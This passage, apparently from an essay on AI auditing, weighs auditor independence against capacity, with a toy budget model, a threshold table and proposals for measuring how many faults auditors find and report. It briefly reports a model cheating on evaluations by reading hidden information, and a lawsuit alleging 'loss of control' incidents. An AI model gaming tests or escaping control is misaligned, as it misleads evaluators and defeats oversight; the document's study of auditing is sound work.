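Pay isn't the only thing that attracts staff, since many of the institute's employees accepted a pay cut to work there. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* that scientific institutions should build collaborative organisations with a clear mission instead of trying to match the highest salaries. For an auditor, that strategy depends on independence, because people who took a pay cut to find dangerous faults have little reason to stay if a minister or a developer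 keeps their findings secret.

People who move from developers to auditors bring knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. Nobody seems to have counted how many evaluators leave to join developers or hope to do so.

The shortage of specialists makes capacity more valuable, but money also buys less of it. A legal exemption from civil service pay scales might therefore add more capacity than a larger budget that the auditor can't spend on the people it needs. Independence also becomes more valuable, because it helps the auditor attract specialists and helps those specialists resist influence from companies that might hire them next.

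### Tests that go out of date

An election authority can use much the same ballot boxes for decades, but a good test of AI can quickly become too easy for new models, as *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human programmer. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to find the model's limit.

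Models can also cheat on tests. Business Standard reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information that helped it complete them. A tester who missed the cheating would have overestimated the model's ability.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want auditors to specify the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance, do extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuously monitor fast-changing systems.

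A one-off grant is a poor way to fund an AI auditor. If a set of tests loses half its usefulness every six months, only a quarter of that usefulness is left after a year. Staff who can design new tests keep their value longer, so an auditor needs a steady income more than a large initial sum. Guaranteed funding for several years would support both the auditor's capacity and its independence.

Frequent releases also affect independence. A company usually appoints its accountants for a year at a time, but an AI evaluator may need new permission for every important model. A developer that releases four such models a year has four chances to exclude an evaluator it found too critical. The rapid pace therefore makes both independence and capacity more valuable.

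Laws also have trouble keeping up with AI. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, worries about how fast the technology moves compared with governments, according to The Star's version of *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A statute that guarantees access and funding should stay useful longer than one that lists the tests an auditor must run.

### Dividing a fixed budget

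An auditor with a fixed yearly budget could spend it on more testers or on a second auditor who repeats some of the tests. More testers would find more faults, while repeat tests would mainly make the original auditor more honest, as they probably did in Gujarat.

The three-step model can show when each is the better choice, given some invented numbers. Let each million dollars spent on testers find 10% of the faults that would otherwise remain undiscovered. Let each million spent on repeat checks remove 30% of the remaining dishonesty. If *t* is the number of millions spent on testers, *c* the number spent on checks, and *h* the share of discovered faults that the auditor would truthfully report without checks, then:

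share found = 1 − 0.9^*t*

share truthfully reported = 1 − (1 − *h*) × 0.7^*c*

The developer acts on half of the reports in every case.

If the auditor has $10 million and *h* is 0.5, spending everything on testers gets 16.3% of faults corrected (0.651 × 0.5 × 0.5). Moving $1 million to repeat checks raises this to 19.9%, and moving $3 million raises it to 21.6%, which is close to the maximum. If *h* is 0.9, moving the first $1 million lowers the result from 29.3% to 28.5%, so the auditor should spend everything on testers.

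The point at which the choice changes depends heavily on the size of the budget.

| Yearly budget | Faults found if all of it pays for testers | First million is better spent on checks if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 19% | 0.25 |
| $5 million | 41% | 0.61 |
| $10 million | 65% | 0.83 |
| $20 million | 88% | 0.95 |

A very small auditor should hire testers first unless it hides most of what it finds. A larger auditor has already found the easier faults, so it gains more from reporting its findings honestly than from hiring another tester.

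The threshold also depends on the assumptions. If a million dollars of repeat checks removed only 10% of the dishonesty, the threshold for a $10 million budget would fall from 0.83 to 0.61. If the checks worked as first assumed but each million spent on testers found only 5% of the remaining faults, the threshold would fall to 0.78. Better access, or a developer that acts on more reports, would raise the total without changing the best split, because it would multiply the result of either choice by the same factor.

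The example probably understates what repeat checks would cost large auditors, which have more tests to repeat. A second auditor would also have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, and it would be of little use if it depended on the same developer. But checking should be easier than it was in Gujarat in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model for the second auditor to test, whereas smoke from a boiler changes from week to week.

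### What data would settle the question

Nobody knows the real value of *h* for any AI auditor, because no evaluator of frontier models has a long enough record to show how many faults it missed or kept quiet about. One could object that any comparison of independence with capacity in AI auditing is therefore guesswork.

The size of the effects may not carry over to AI auditors. The direction of some of them is more likely to, because an AI auditor whom the client chooses, pays and can drop has much the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat. Evidence about protection from ministers is a weaker guide, because the effects of that protection varied so much between countries and sectors.

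Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of audits and auditors. They also propose a non-profit body, with government-approved standards, to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. To compare independence with capacity, such a body would need to record who chose and paid each auditor, how many people worked on the audit and for how long, what access they requested and received, what they found, and whether a later test confirmed that the problems were fixed.

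It would also need an estimate of the total number of faults. Two auditors can provide this by testing the same model separately. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. By that estimate, the first auditor found about 67% of the faults and the second found 50%. The real total is probably higher, because both auditors will tend to find the faults that are easy to spot.

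These lists would have to come from the auditors' working notes, since a published report leaves out whatever an auditor decided to hide. To separate skill from honesty more cleanly, a third party could build a known flaw into a test model, then check whether the auditor recorded it in its notes and whether it included it in the report. Randomly varying who pays the auditor would show the effect of independence, and randomly varying the team's size would show the effect of capacity.

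Researchers could compare hundreds of individual findings, even though there are too few developers for a comparison of that many companies. They would need about 120 discovered faults under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if truthful reporting rose from 70% to 85%. They would need more if faults in the same model tended to be either all reported truthfully or all not.

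Court cases could supply some evidence sooner. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". If the case makes records of those incidents public, researchers could check which ones outside evaluators knew about, which they reported, and which happened in systems they were never allowed to see.
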